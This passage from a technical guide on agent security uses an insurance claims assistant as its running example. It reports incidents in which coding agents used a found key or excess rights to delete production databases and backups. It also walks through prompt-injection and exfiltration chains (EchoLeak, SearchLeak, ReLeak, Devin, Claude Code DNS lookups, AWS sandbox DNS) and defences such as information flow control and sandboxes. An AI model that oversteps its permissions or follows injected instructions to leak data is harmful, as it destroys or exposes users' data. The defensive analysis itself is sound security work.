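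The operator can also fix the cause by making every tool return an error when it has no usable value. To confirm that an action happened, the operator shouldn't rely on the model's output at all. The email tool can return a receipt when the mail server accepts a message, and the orchestrating program can show "sent" to the adjuster only if it has that receipt. The receipt confirms that a message left the system, but not that its contents were correct.

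### Deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus in the coding tool Cursor, found a key in the company's code during a routine task. It used the key to delete the database and then the backups.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar loss in July. Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data.

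Both losses combined a model's mistake with excessive permission. In Antipov's case, the agent was wrong about which database it was using, and its rights let it destroy live data. At PocketOS, the agent used a key it had found in the code, which gave it access to the production database. A better model might have made either mistake less likely, but credentials that could not delete production data would have prevented both deletions. Antipov's report likewise treats the case as a lesson in the danger of unrestricted rights.

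Such accidents also happen outside software companies. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. We can't calculate a rate from this count because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without damage.

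A dry run can reveal this kind of mistake before it does harm. The tool reports what an action would change, such as "delete 2,140 claims from production", without changing anything. An adjuster who expected to remove one duplicate would stop after reading this, but the model might continue. The orchestrating program should therefore enforce a limit, such as one claim per request, and send anything larger to a person. It must also make sure that the final command affects the same records as the preview.

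Reversible actions help when every earlier check has failed. The claims server could mark a claim as deleted and keep its data for 30 days, and the operator could store backups under an account that the assistant can't use. The protection would fail, as it did at PocketOS, if the assistant could shorten the 30 days or empty the archive.

Insurer A can restore a deleted claim this way, but it can't recall a medical report emailed to a stranger. Similarly, removing a malicious package doesn't retrieve the files its code copied during installation. For these actions, only a check before the tool acts is useful, so the operator has to rely on approved recipients and packages.

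## Tool misuse and the checks that can stop it

Checking each call against a list of approved recipients can miss harm caused by a series of permitted calls. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the plumber's estimate makes the model open the claimant's medical report, summarise it, and fetch a web page whose address contains the summary, which sends the summary to the site's operator. A server that checks each call separately would allow all three, because the adjuster is allowed to open the report, the assistant is allowed to summarise documents, and the web-page tool is allowed to visit public sites.

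Chen and colleagues describe a similar chain on a programmer's computer. The programmer asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the programmer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. It runs with the programmer's permissions, so the operating system allows every step, and the steps appear in the logs as ordinary tool calls.

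The operator can stop such a chain by removing a permission it depends on or by adding a check that takes earlier steps into account.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The claims assistant meets all three conditions. If it couldn't open the medical report, it couldn't leak it. If it read only insurer A's own policies, the plumber couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't contact anyone outside A, it might still follow the plumber's instructions, but the plumber would receive nothing.

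The route by which data leaves the system is the easiest of the three to overlook. Even with email switched off, the web-page tool can send data out as part of a web address. An image in a reply can also carry data out, as in the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's memory, and so can a link to a saved file.

These conditions apply only to theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete a claim or change a plumber's account number needs only untrusted content and a tool that can make the change, not a way to get data out.

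### EchoLeak and two attacks from 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee one email, which the employee didn't have to open. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft tracks it as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces it to a combination of the attacker's email, Copilot's access to company data, Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out.

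Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack crossed one boundary after another:

1. **From the email to the context window.** Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked a work question. Microsoft's injection classifier missed it because it resembled a normal business request.
2. **From private files to the answer.** Copilot had the employee's permission to read internal files, and it put sensitive details from them into a web address in its answer.
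3. **From the answer to the screen.** A filter should have removed outside links, but it didn't recognise one way of writing them.
4. **From the screen to the internet.** The employee's app automatically loaded the address as an image. The app could load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. That service delivered the data to the attacker.

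The Teams service was a confused deputy. The approved list checked only the first address. A rule that checked the final destination would have stopped the theft even after the classifier and link filter had failed. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the context window, although Copilot would then miss some relevant information.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

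A related attack, Shadowleak, made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a user's Gmail account. The request came from the agent's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network might not have recorded it. The claims assistant also fetches pages from a server, so the operator has to restrict outbound requests on that server, not in the adjuster's browser.

Copilot had similar flaws in 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three attacks that Cato disclosed on 3 December. Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved during a legitimate request. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox for that code blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the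 three paths between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' complaint that "too little progress has been made" since they exposed a similar flaw a year earlier.

In June, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another Copilot attack, found by the security company Varonis. The employee had to click a link on a genuine Microsoft domain. According to TechRadar, the attack combined three flaws that could do little harm separately. Text in the link became a prompt for Copilot, a timing error affected how the page displayed the answer, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an address that the page could not. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Varonis called the chain critical, while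 Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click.

In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an approved Microsoft service carried the data out. Operators therefore have to leave any service that fetches other URLs for its callers off their lists of approved sites.

### Whether to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, so that security rules hold whatever the model outputs. The paper bases this approach on five principles:

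- **Least privilege:** each part has only the permissions that its task requires.
- **Tamper resistance:** attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base, and neither can the model.
- **Complete mediation:** the reference monitor checks every request, with no way around it.
- **Secure information flow:** private data does not reach anyone without the right to it, even through a series of permitted steps.
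- **Human weak link:** the design allows for users who misunderstand a prompt, administrators who grant too much and developers who write bugs.

It then applies these principles to eleven attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products.

| Attack | What happened | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | A message made Copilot hide private data in a link, which the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
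| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made this coding agent publish its files on the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, secrets | Planted text made the agent send out stored keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory | A document planted a lasting instruction to send out conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own settings and could then run an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
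| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to code running in the user's browser, which stole a login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A browsing agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
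| Cursor | A support ticket made a code editor reveal secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | The agent leaked secrets through address lookups | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, and six broke least privilege. These counts don't reliably show how often each principle fails in practice, because ten of the attacks come from Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace The Red is among the paper's listed affiliations, and most of them aim to extract data. The classification is also inconsistent in places. The paper's discussion of the ChatGPT memory attack includes a breach of least privilege that its summary omits.

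Dehghantanha's survey includes the model's weights and the system prompt in the trusted computing base, along with the sandboxes, the stored credentials and the program that indexes documents. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate. These positions are compatible if the trusted computing base means the parts an attacker must not tamper with, since someone who replaced the model's weights could harm the claims assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term for the parts that must behave correctly for the rules to hold, and nobody can guarantee that a language model will.

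An operator who treats the model as trusted will control who can change its weights and prompt, but may also rely on the prompt to keep the two insurers' claims apart. An injection could defeat that separation without anyone changing the weights. If the operator treats the model as untrusted, the database account has to enforce the separation, and the operator can switch models without having to show again that the records are separate.

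This second approach takes more engineering, and its checks will sometimes block legitimate work, but it is still the better basis for permissions. The operator should also protect the model's weights, because a tampered model could write misleading letters to claimants without breaking any permission rule.

### Permission lists and human approval

A permission list states which tools the assistant may call and, ideally, with which arguments. Some systems choose the tools once per task. AgentDojo, the test bed of everyday agent tasks, includes a defence of this type. Before work begins, a model removes the tools that the task doesn't seem to need. *NOMOS* (2026) compared this filter with its own method, which turns a written policy into a check on every call.

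With the tool filter, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed 58.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 79.2%. A task may need email, but keeping the email tool available throughout also lets an injected instruction send a message. NOMOS stopped every attack but lowered task success by 8.3 percentage points. That drop is four runs out of 48, since the test had only 16 ordinary tasks, each run three times. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text barely lowered task success, but about a third of injections still succeeded.

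Human approval can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. An adjuster might notice that a letter discloses a diagnosis to a landlord who only needs to know when repairs will start. But people who receive many requests may approve them out of habit, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call "confirmation fatigue" in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Some users avoid the requests altogether. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had switched off approval for the ticket system or turned on automatic running.

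*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues against asking users to approve every page a browsing agent opens, since they may lack the patience or knowledge to judge each request. The paper's argument does not rest on measurements of user behaviour, but it matches how the Cursor users had set up their software.

Approval works better when the system requests it rarely and explains what is unusual. The adjuster can judge the risk more easily from "Send claim 482931 to an address that appears only in the claimant's PDF?" than from "Allow the email tool?" To ask the more specific question, the system has to track where the address came from.

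### One model to plan and another to read

A system can also keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. Costa and colleagues credit this design, the Dual LLM pattern, to Simon Willison. A planning model receives the user's request and decides on the steps, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the documents. The orchestrating program stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, so the planning model can refer to an answer without seeing its text.

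For the burst-pipe claim, the process would look like this:

1. The planning model reads the adjuster's request and asks for the policy and the estimate. The program stores both and returns only their variable names.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to list anything missing from the estimate. The program stores the list in a third variable.
3. The planning model calls the email tool with the claimant's address on file and the name of the third variable.
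4. The program inserts the list and sends the email.

The hidden paragraph can affect the list but not the choice of tool or recipient. It could still make the quarantined model report that nothing is missing, so the adjuster has to check the letter.

This arrangement is awkward when the next step depends on a document's contents. Suppose the assistant should book an inspection only if the estimate mentions structural damage. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no before showing it to the planning model. A dishonest plumber can still cause an unnecessary inspection but cannot send the planning model a new instruction through that answer.

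CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planning model write its steps as a program. An interpreter then runs the program and checks each action against a policy. Separating the models is not enough without that check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policy on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

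### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control supplies the missing history. It labels data by source and permitted readers, carries the labels along and refuses any flow that breaks a rule. In FIDES, each label has a trust level t and a set of permitted readers R. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result has the lower trust level and only the readers that both labels permit:

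(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (lower of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with", and ∩ keeps only the members that two sets share. Suppose the assistant drafts a message using a claimant's PDF and insurer A's internal record of the claim.

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's PDF | Untrusted | A's staff and the claimant |
| Insurer A's record | Trusted | A's staff |
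| Message based on both | Untrusted | A's staff |

Before sending the message, the system applies two rules. The reader rule requires that every recipient be allowed to read the message. The trust rule requires that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient both come from trusted data.

An email to an outsider fails the reader rule, so the system refuses to send it even if the adjuster requested it. An email to A's fraud team passes the reader rule. If the adjuster chose the fraud team as the recipient, the email also passes the trust rule and the system sends it. If the address came from the PDF, the email fails the trust rule and the system asks the adjuster for approval. In either case, the message may contain untrusted text, such as a plumber's prices, because the reader can judge it.

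The rules also block this message from being sent to the claimant, who is not allowed to read A's internal record. The assistant can avoid the problem by using only the policy and the estimate to write the letter about missing items, since the claimant is allowed to read both.

A simple agent can't apply these rules usefully because, once it has read the PDF, its entire context window and every later call it makes are untrusted. FIDES prevents this by putting any data with a stricter label into a variable, so the planning model's context stays trusted.

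Labels follow data that the system copies, but they don't cover everything an observer could infer. If the assistant opened a clinic's website only when a claim mentioned a certain illness, the site's owner could infer from the visit that a claim had mentioned it, even if the address contained no private data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly all outside calls after the agent had read anything confidential.

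The problem is harder when the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill as described in a file that an attacker can edit. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that several independent systems have trouble with such cases and treats them as a general limit of information flow control. If an adjuster tells the assistant to "do whatever the estimate asks", the adjuster gives the plumber authority that labels cannot remove.

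### When labels spread too far

Combining data can only lower its trust level and remove permitted readers. In a long task, the labels may therefore become so strict that the system allows almost nothing, a problem researchers call label creep. If the assistant kept a single summary covering all claims at both insurers, no one would be permitted to read it, because no one is on both A's staff and B's staff.

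In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among agents that share a task. Most of their experiments used 20 tool calls per task. When a task had four sensitive calls and five agents connected through one central agent, the share of calls affected by a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher than in the best possible arrangement. The central agent passes on messages for all the others, so it collects their labels. The claims assistant's orchestrating program is in the same position.

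Direct connections between agents reduced label creep, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But the number of connections to monitor grows quickly, from 10 among five agents that can all communicate to 190 among 20. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement can prevent label creep completely. That conclusion follows partly from their assumption that labels never become less strict, and the simulation didn't include a language model.

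Systems can relax a label deliberately. Declassification releases selected private data, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Insurer A might let the assistant tell claimants their payment date but nothing else from its internal record. Someone has to decide on each exception, and one that is too broad again allows the data flow that the label had blocked.

Another approach is to keep only the labels of data that influenced a call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs had an influence. In a test on AgentDojo, it removed 50.0% of label creep, while almost all the harmful calls kept the labels of the text that caused them. But it missed an influence in 3.9% of episodes. An operator who relies on such estimates gets more work done but loses the certainty that was the main reason for using labels.

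### What the protection costs

Most of these systems were tested on AgentDojo, which measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) both tested CaMeL. *SPA* (2026) plans before reading any data and can then add label checks. *Kairos* (2026) uses a second model to help check an agent's actions at the system boundary. An arrow in the table shows the change when the protection is on.

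| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o, in Costa and colleagues' test | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw*'s test | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.4-mini, in *AutoDojo*'s test | 8.7% → 1.8% | 77.2% → 52.6% |
| *SPA*, adding label checks to a fixed plan | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| *Kairos*, first agent | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
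| *Kairos*, second agent | 28.3% → 1.3% | 87.0% → 84.6% |

The rows use different models and attacks, so they aren't a ranking of the systems. The FIDES percentages for ordinary tasks are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent had to obey the same rules and completed only 42% of the tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the advantage grew to 16%.

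The FIDES test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The claims assistant's operator has no list of attacks to work from and must decide in advance whether, for example, the name of an uploaded file could carry an instruction.

SPA shows why an operator should examine each layer separately. Planning before reading stopped 945 of 949 attacks. The label checks stopped the other four but also rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. An operator might accept that rejection rate for payments but not for drafting letters.

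Kairos barely reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and SecureClaw completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks compared with CaMeL's 29. In each case, the newer system's developers ran the test. Kairos's second model could also be a target. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that any model acting as a reference monitor can be manipulated. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) avoids separate planning and reading models by tracking permissions in the code that the agent writes. This design blocked every attack except one that AgentDojo arguably scored incorrectly, and its task success was similar to CaMeL's.

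The extra model calls cost money too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) ran both older systems on 17 tasks in which an agent operated a computer through its screen, with up to five attempts each. CaMeL cost $5.40 in total (about $0.32 per task), and FIDES cost $76.07 (about $4.47 per task). FIDES used 51.7 million input tokens, compared with 1.8 million for the unprotected agent. The claims assistant calls tools directly and doesn't process screens, so its costs could be quite different.

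### Whether stronger models make this unnecessary

Models have become much harder to attack through prompt injection, so an operator might reasonably ask whether these systems are worth the drop in completed tasks. In *AutoDojo*'s tests without a defence, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with fixed texts and 1.8% with generated ones. That is as low as GPT-5.4-mini's rate with CaMeL, and Haiku completed 70.2% of ordinary tasks.

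The comparison favours using a robust model for work in which a mistake does little harm. But in the same test, generated attacks against DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded 16.5% of the time, so the operator would depend on one supplier's training. Attackers can also keep trying against any model. A reference monitor blocks a prohibited email whether an attack or the model's own mistake caused it. The two protections work well together because a robust model triggers fewer refusals and approval requests.

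A weakness of rules is that somebody has to write them and define terms such as "sensitive". According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, existing tools that translate written policies into formal rules usually rely on a language model, and nobody verifies the result. Even an automatic comparison of the policy with the rules would sometimes be wrong, because ordinary language is ambiguous.

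For the claims assistant, the operator can start with rules for the few actions that would do serious harm, such as paying money, deleting claims and sending files outside the insurer, and leave the wording of letters to the model and the adjuster. If a rule is too loose, the operator can tighten it, and everything the old rule blocked will stay blocked. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because a model that learns to resist one attack may become more vulnerable to another.

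## Sandboxes for code that agents run

A reference monitor can compare an email's recipient with the claimant's address on file. Checking a call to the claims assistant's code tool is much harder because the argument is an entire program. The model may have written that program after reading a hidden paragraph in the plumber's estimate, and nobody reviews it before it runs. The operator therefore has to limit what the program can access while it runs.

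A sandbox isolates a program from the host machine, but it must leave some channels open because a program with no input or output would be useless. Several of the best-documented failures of agent sandboxes happened through these channels, without a breach of the isolation itself.

### Five kinds of wall

A program must make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, connect to another machine or start another program. The main kinds of isolation differ in what handles these calls.

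With process restrictions, a program uses the host's kernel, which blocks anything outside a set of rules. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox of this type built on the Linux features Landlock, which limits access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which filters system calls. A container also uses the host's kernel but gives the program its own view of files, processes and networks. gVisor adds a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles the sandbox's system calls and makes fewer calls of its own to the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel.

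WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls directly and can only use functions that its runtime provides. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions, such as ones for reading files in a chosen folder.

| Isolation | What it shares with the host | Start-up | Other costs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
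| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for the older tools bubblewrap and firejail | No measurable slowdown for Sandlock in a database test | Forbidden file and network access, but not an attack on the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | About 300 ms for Docker without administrator rights | Ordinary Docker ran the same test at 76% of normal speed | The same, plus damage to the container's own system files |
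| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A smaller part of the kernel | About 200 ms | Slower for programs that make many system calls | Many attacks on the host's kernel |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | The hardware and the program that manages the virtual machines | About 100 ms for Firecracker | More memory | Attacks on the microVM's own kernel |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and the process it runs in | No operating system to start | Developers must compile or adapt each program | Any access that the runtime doesn't offer, unless the runtime has a flaw |

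The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng's comparison of these tools, but their own speed tests covered only Sandlock and ordinary Docker on one workstation. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report the opposite order for two of the rows, with containers starting faster than Firecracker microVMs. DeepSeek's platform creates about 3 million sandboxes a day on about 160 machines, each of which can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Start-up time also depends on what the sandbox has to load. For example, a script using pandas, a popular data-analysis package, needs a sandbox with pandas installed, which the system may have to fetch from remote storage (*Readie*, 2026).

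The argument for accepting a microVM's extra delay is that code inside it doesn't share the host's kernel. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), one kernel flaw is enough to escape from a container. Code in a microVM has its own stripped-down kernel, so it would have to break through the program that manages the virtual machine to reach the host (*SideKernel*, 2026). Wang and Zheng, who built the fastest option in the table, still recommend a microVM when hostile code from several tenants shares a machine. This applies to the claims assistant, since claimants of both insurers can influence the code it runs. The microVM adds a tenth of a second, which adjusters won't notice because they already wait seconds for the model.

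WebAssembly would be enough for adding up an estimate, but it supports fewer programs than other sandboxes do. Of the 30 test programs in one set, described below, half could run only as ordinary programs, not as WebAssembly. A sandbox that needs a GPU also depends on the GPU driver and container toolkit, and flaws in either can break its isolation.

### Reusing a sandbox

Operators can save time by reusing a sandbox, but the next job may then have access to the previous job's files. DeepSeek's platform runs short tasks in reusable containers, with only best-effort cleanup between tasks. Huang, Tang and colleagues recommend stronger isolation for security-sensitive work. *Readie* describes a related shortcut in which requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them.

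*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new, short-lived sandbox for each session. Keeping a pool of clean sandboxes already running avoids most of the startup delay. In the claims assistant, the operator should destroy the sandbox when the adjuster finishes with the burst-pipe claim, so that code run for one of B's claims can't read A's estimate from a temporary folder.

### What passes through the wall on purpose

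The operator may open a sandbox to five things:

- Mounted files, such as a copy of the estimate. If the operator mounts the whole upload folder instead, the code can read every claimant's documents.
- Credentials, often as environment variables, which are settings that a program can read when it runs. Any code in the sandbox can usually read them too.
- Package downloads. Installing a package may run its code, and a registry that accepts uploads can also carry data out.
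- Name lookups. The name that a program looks up can itself contain data.
- Network access, which lets code send anything it has read to any address it can reach.

Strong isolation gives little protection if one of these openings is too broad. Suppose the operator gives a microVM internet access and a key to the claims database. A hidden instruction could lead the model to write a program that reads B's records and uploads them to a stranger's site. The program wouldn't need a flaw in either kernel, because it would use only the key and connection the operator had supplied.

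Some of a sandbox's openings can be narrowed without preventing the agent's work. *Tracekit Box* (2026) lets an agent use credentials that stay outside its sandbox. In such a design, a proxy on the host adds the real key to approved requests, so code inside the sandbox can't copy it. That code can still misuse the key by sending a harmful request to an approved service, so the key also needs narrow permissions.

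Wang and Zheng point out that a program restricted to approved IP addresses can still reach an attacker's endpoint, for example when the attacker's site shares a server with an approved one. Sandlock can therefore check the site's name, the type of request and the page requested. For encrypted traffic, the sandboxed program must trust a certificate that lets the proxy read its requests. Checking individual messages raised a typical round trip between two test programs from 20 to 55 microseconds, a trivial delay compared with the time a language model call takes.

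The permissions a program needs may also change during a task. It might need the network while it installs packages but not while it processes the estimate. Huang, Tang and colleagues let each sandbox have its own rules, so a job can use Python's package registry but not JavaScript's. Sandlock can withdraw network access as soon as installation ends. It can also split a task into stages, so that one stage reads private files without network access and the next has network access but can't open those files. Whatever the first stage passes to the second can still leave over the network, because Sandlock doesn't evaluate the content.

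For the burst-pipe claim, the operator can avoid most of these decisions. The program only has to add up prices, so it needs a copy of the estimate and a few packages the operator installed beforehand. It needs no credentials, lookups or network access. Its output still returns to the model's context window, where an injected instruction could affect the next tool call.

### Claude Code and name lookups

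When a program looks up a domain name, the query can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, where the owner can read the full name. If the program puts a secret into that name, the secret leaves the machine even if the program never connects to that domain.

The Claude Code flaw described earlier, which let the agent run ping without approval, could leak secret keys from a developer's machine this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. It lists versions before 1.0.4 as affected and rates the severity 7.1 or 7.5 out of 10, depending on the scoring system. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June 2025, and automatic updates delivered the fix to most users.

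Outbound control failed because Claude Code checked commands by name, and the lookup was a side effect of a command that seemed harmless. A name server that refused to forward queries for unapproved domains would have stopped the transfer, whichever command triggered the lookup. Denying the agent access to the secret keys would also have protected them.

Claude Code later gained a network sandbox that sends all outbound traffic through a local proxy with a list of approved sites. The proxy is a better place for the check because it covers every command, but it must interpret every destination correctly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan described two ways around the sandbox. On 21 May, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) warned that an attacker could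 combine such a bypass with prompt injection to steal data.

### A managed code interpreter with the same gap

Customers who rent a sandbox from a cloud provider still need to check its openings. Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. BeyondTrust (2026), an access-management software company, found that the service's "Sandbox" network mode still resolved public domain names. AWS had advertised the mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

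BeyondTrust's researchers showed that an outsider could use DNS lookups to send commands to code in the sandbox and receive the results without breaking out of the microVM. An attacker would first need to get code running inside, but the interpreter is designed to run code, and a document the model reads may influence what that code does.

The researchers also used the sandbox's permissions to read files in AWS's object storage, including customer records made up for the demonstration. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit would have allowed much more. It could read all the account's object storage and stored secrets, and had full access to one of AWS's database services. For the claims assistant, that combination could expose both insurers' files through a sandbox that supposedly had no outside access.

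AWS and BeyondTrust disagreed about whether this was a flaw. AWS said the service worked as expected and the sandbox needed name lookups to reach object storage. A program that uses only AWS's storage does need some lookups, but it doesn't need to look up a stranger's domain. Customers who wanted complete isolation could choose another mode and control the network themselves.

AWS's handling of the report also changed several times:

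| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the problem |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deployed a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix and was working on a stronger one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decided to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS blocked this use of lookups |

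An operator who had read only the advertised description would have had no reason to look for the gap during those months. The operator could have found it with a simple test, by looking up a name in their own domain from inside the sandbox and checking whether the query arrived. A narrow role would have limited the theft to files that the sandbox needed.

### Permission rules for MCP servers

Sandboxes are also useful for tools that the operator did not write. A local MCP server normally runs with the same privileges as the program that starts it, so a currency converter could read the user's private keys. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to these servers, most of which, like phone apps, do a fixed set of jobs.

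In AgentBound, a server's developer writes a file called a manifest that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The user then approves particular folders and sites. AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and settings. After installing the server's package, it blocks connections to any site the user hasn't approved. The developer doesn't have to change the server's code.

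To make adoption easier, the team had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their code and documentation. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed to read environment variables, 74.1% needed to read files and 49.3% needed to write them. A blanket ban on network or file access would therefore break most servers, so it matters which particular folders and sites each server can access.

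Bühler and colleagues report that the manifests were 80.9% accurate according to developers. The team asked the developers of 96 servers, but the percentage covers only the 21 who reached a verdict. Of these, 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it or asked for corrections. Another four were still discussing it, and 71 did not reply.

The team also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic versions agreed on 787 of 816 individual permissions, or 96.4%. This figure overstates the agreement, because most servers need only a few permissions and the total includes every permission that both versions left out. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were on the safe side. In 23 cases, the automatic manifest omitted a permission that the hand-written one included, which might stop the server from working. In six, it included an extra one.

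The security test covered 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and a custom server that tried to steal a private key. AgentBound protected the key. It also stopped the attacks on eight of the 14 servers and some of those on a ninth. The blocked attacks included two in which a server switched to an unapproved internet address.

The attacks on the other five stayed within the permissions or did not involve the computer's files or connections. The poisoned description of one time server contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. Both servers used only the access they needed, so the container had nothing to block. AgentBound also couldn't prevent malicious input from changing a database command, because the server had permission to use the database. In the claims assistant, AgentBound could block a local weather server's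 access to claimants' files but couldn't stop that server's description from misleading the model about an email.

AgentBound added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. But the tests used manifests that someone had written or checked, and a user who approves access to an entire home folder would get much less protection. AgentBound also relies on Docker and the host's kernel, so it has the same weakness as other containers. Its network rules use IP addresses, so they don't distinguish between sites that share one.

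### Checking what servers return

A permission list defines what a server may read, but not whether the server will pass that data to the model. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, now called SandScope, that tests this before an operator adopts a server. It plants unique marker values in environment variables, files and tool-call arguments, then runs the server and searches the text the server returns for those markers.

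SandScope can run suitable programs in WebAssembly with access to only selected files and settings. It runs other servers as ordinary programs, which does not contain them, so Tan and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox such as Docker.

In a test on 30 programs with known behaviour, SandScope found 16 of the 18 problems and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. Both misses were programs designed to contact an attacker's server without showing any sign of it in their output. The tool could recognise markers in several simple encodings, but encryption, compression or a summary in different words would hide them.

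Real servers were much harder to test. Tan and colleagues selected 100 popular code repositories and could prepare 91 for scanning, but only 35 completed a basic scan. Of the other 56, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start properly and six failed or timed out during a call. When the 35 were tested more deeply, 33 ran again and 12 of those returned at least one marker.

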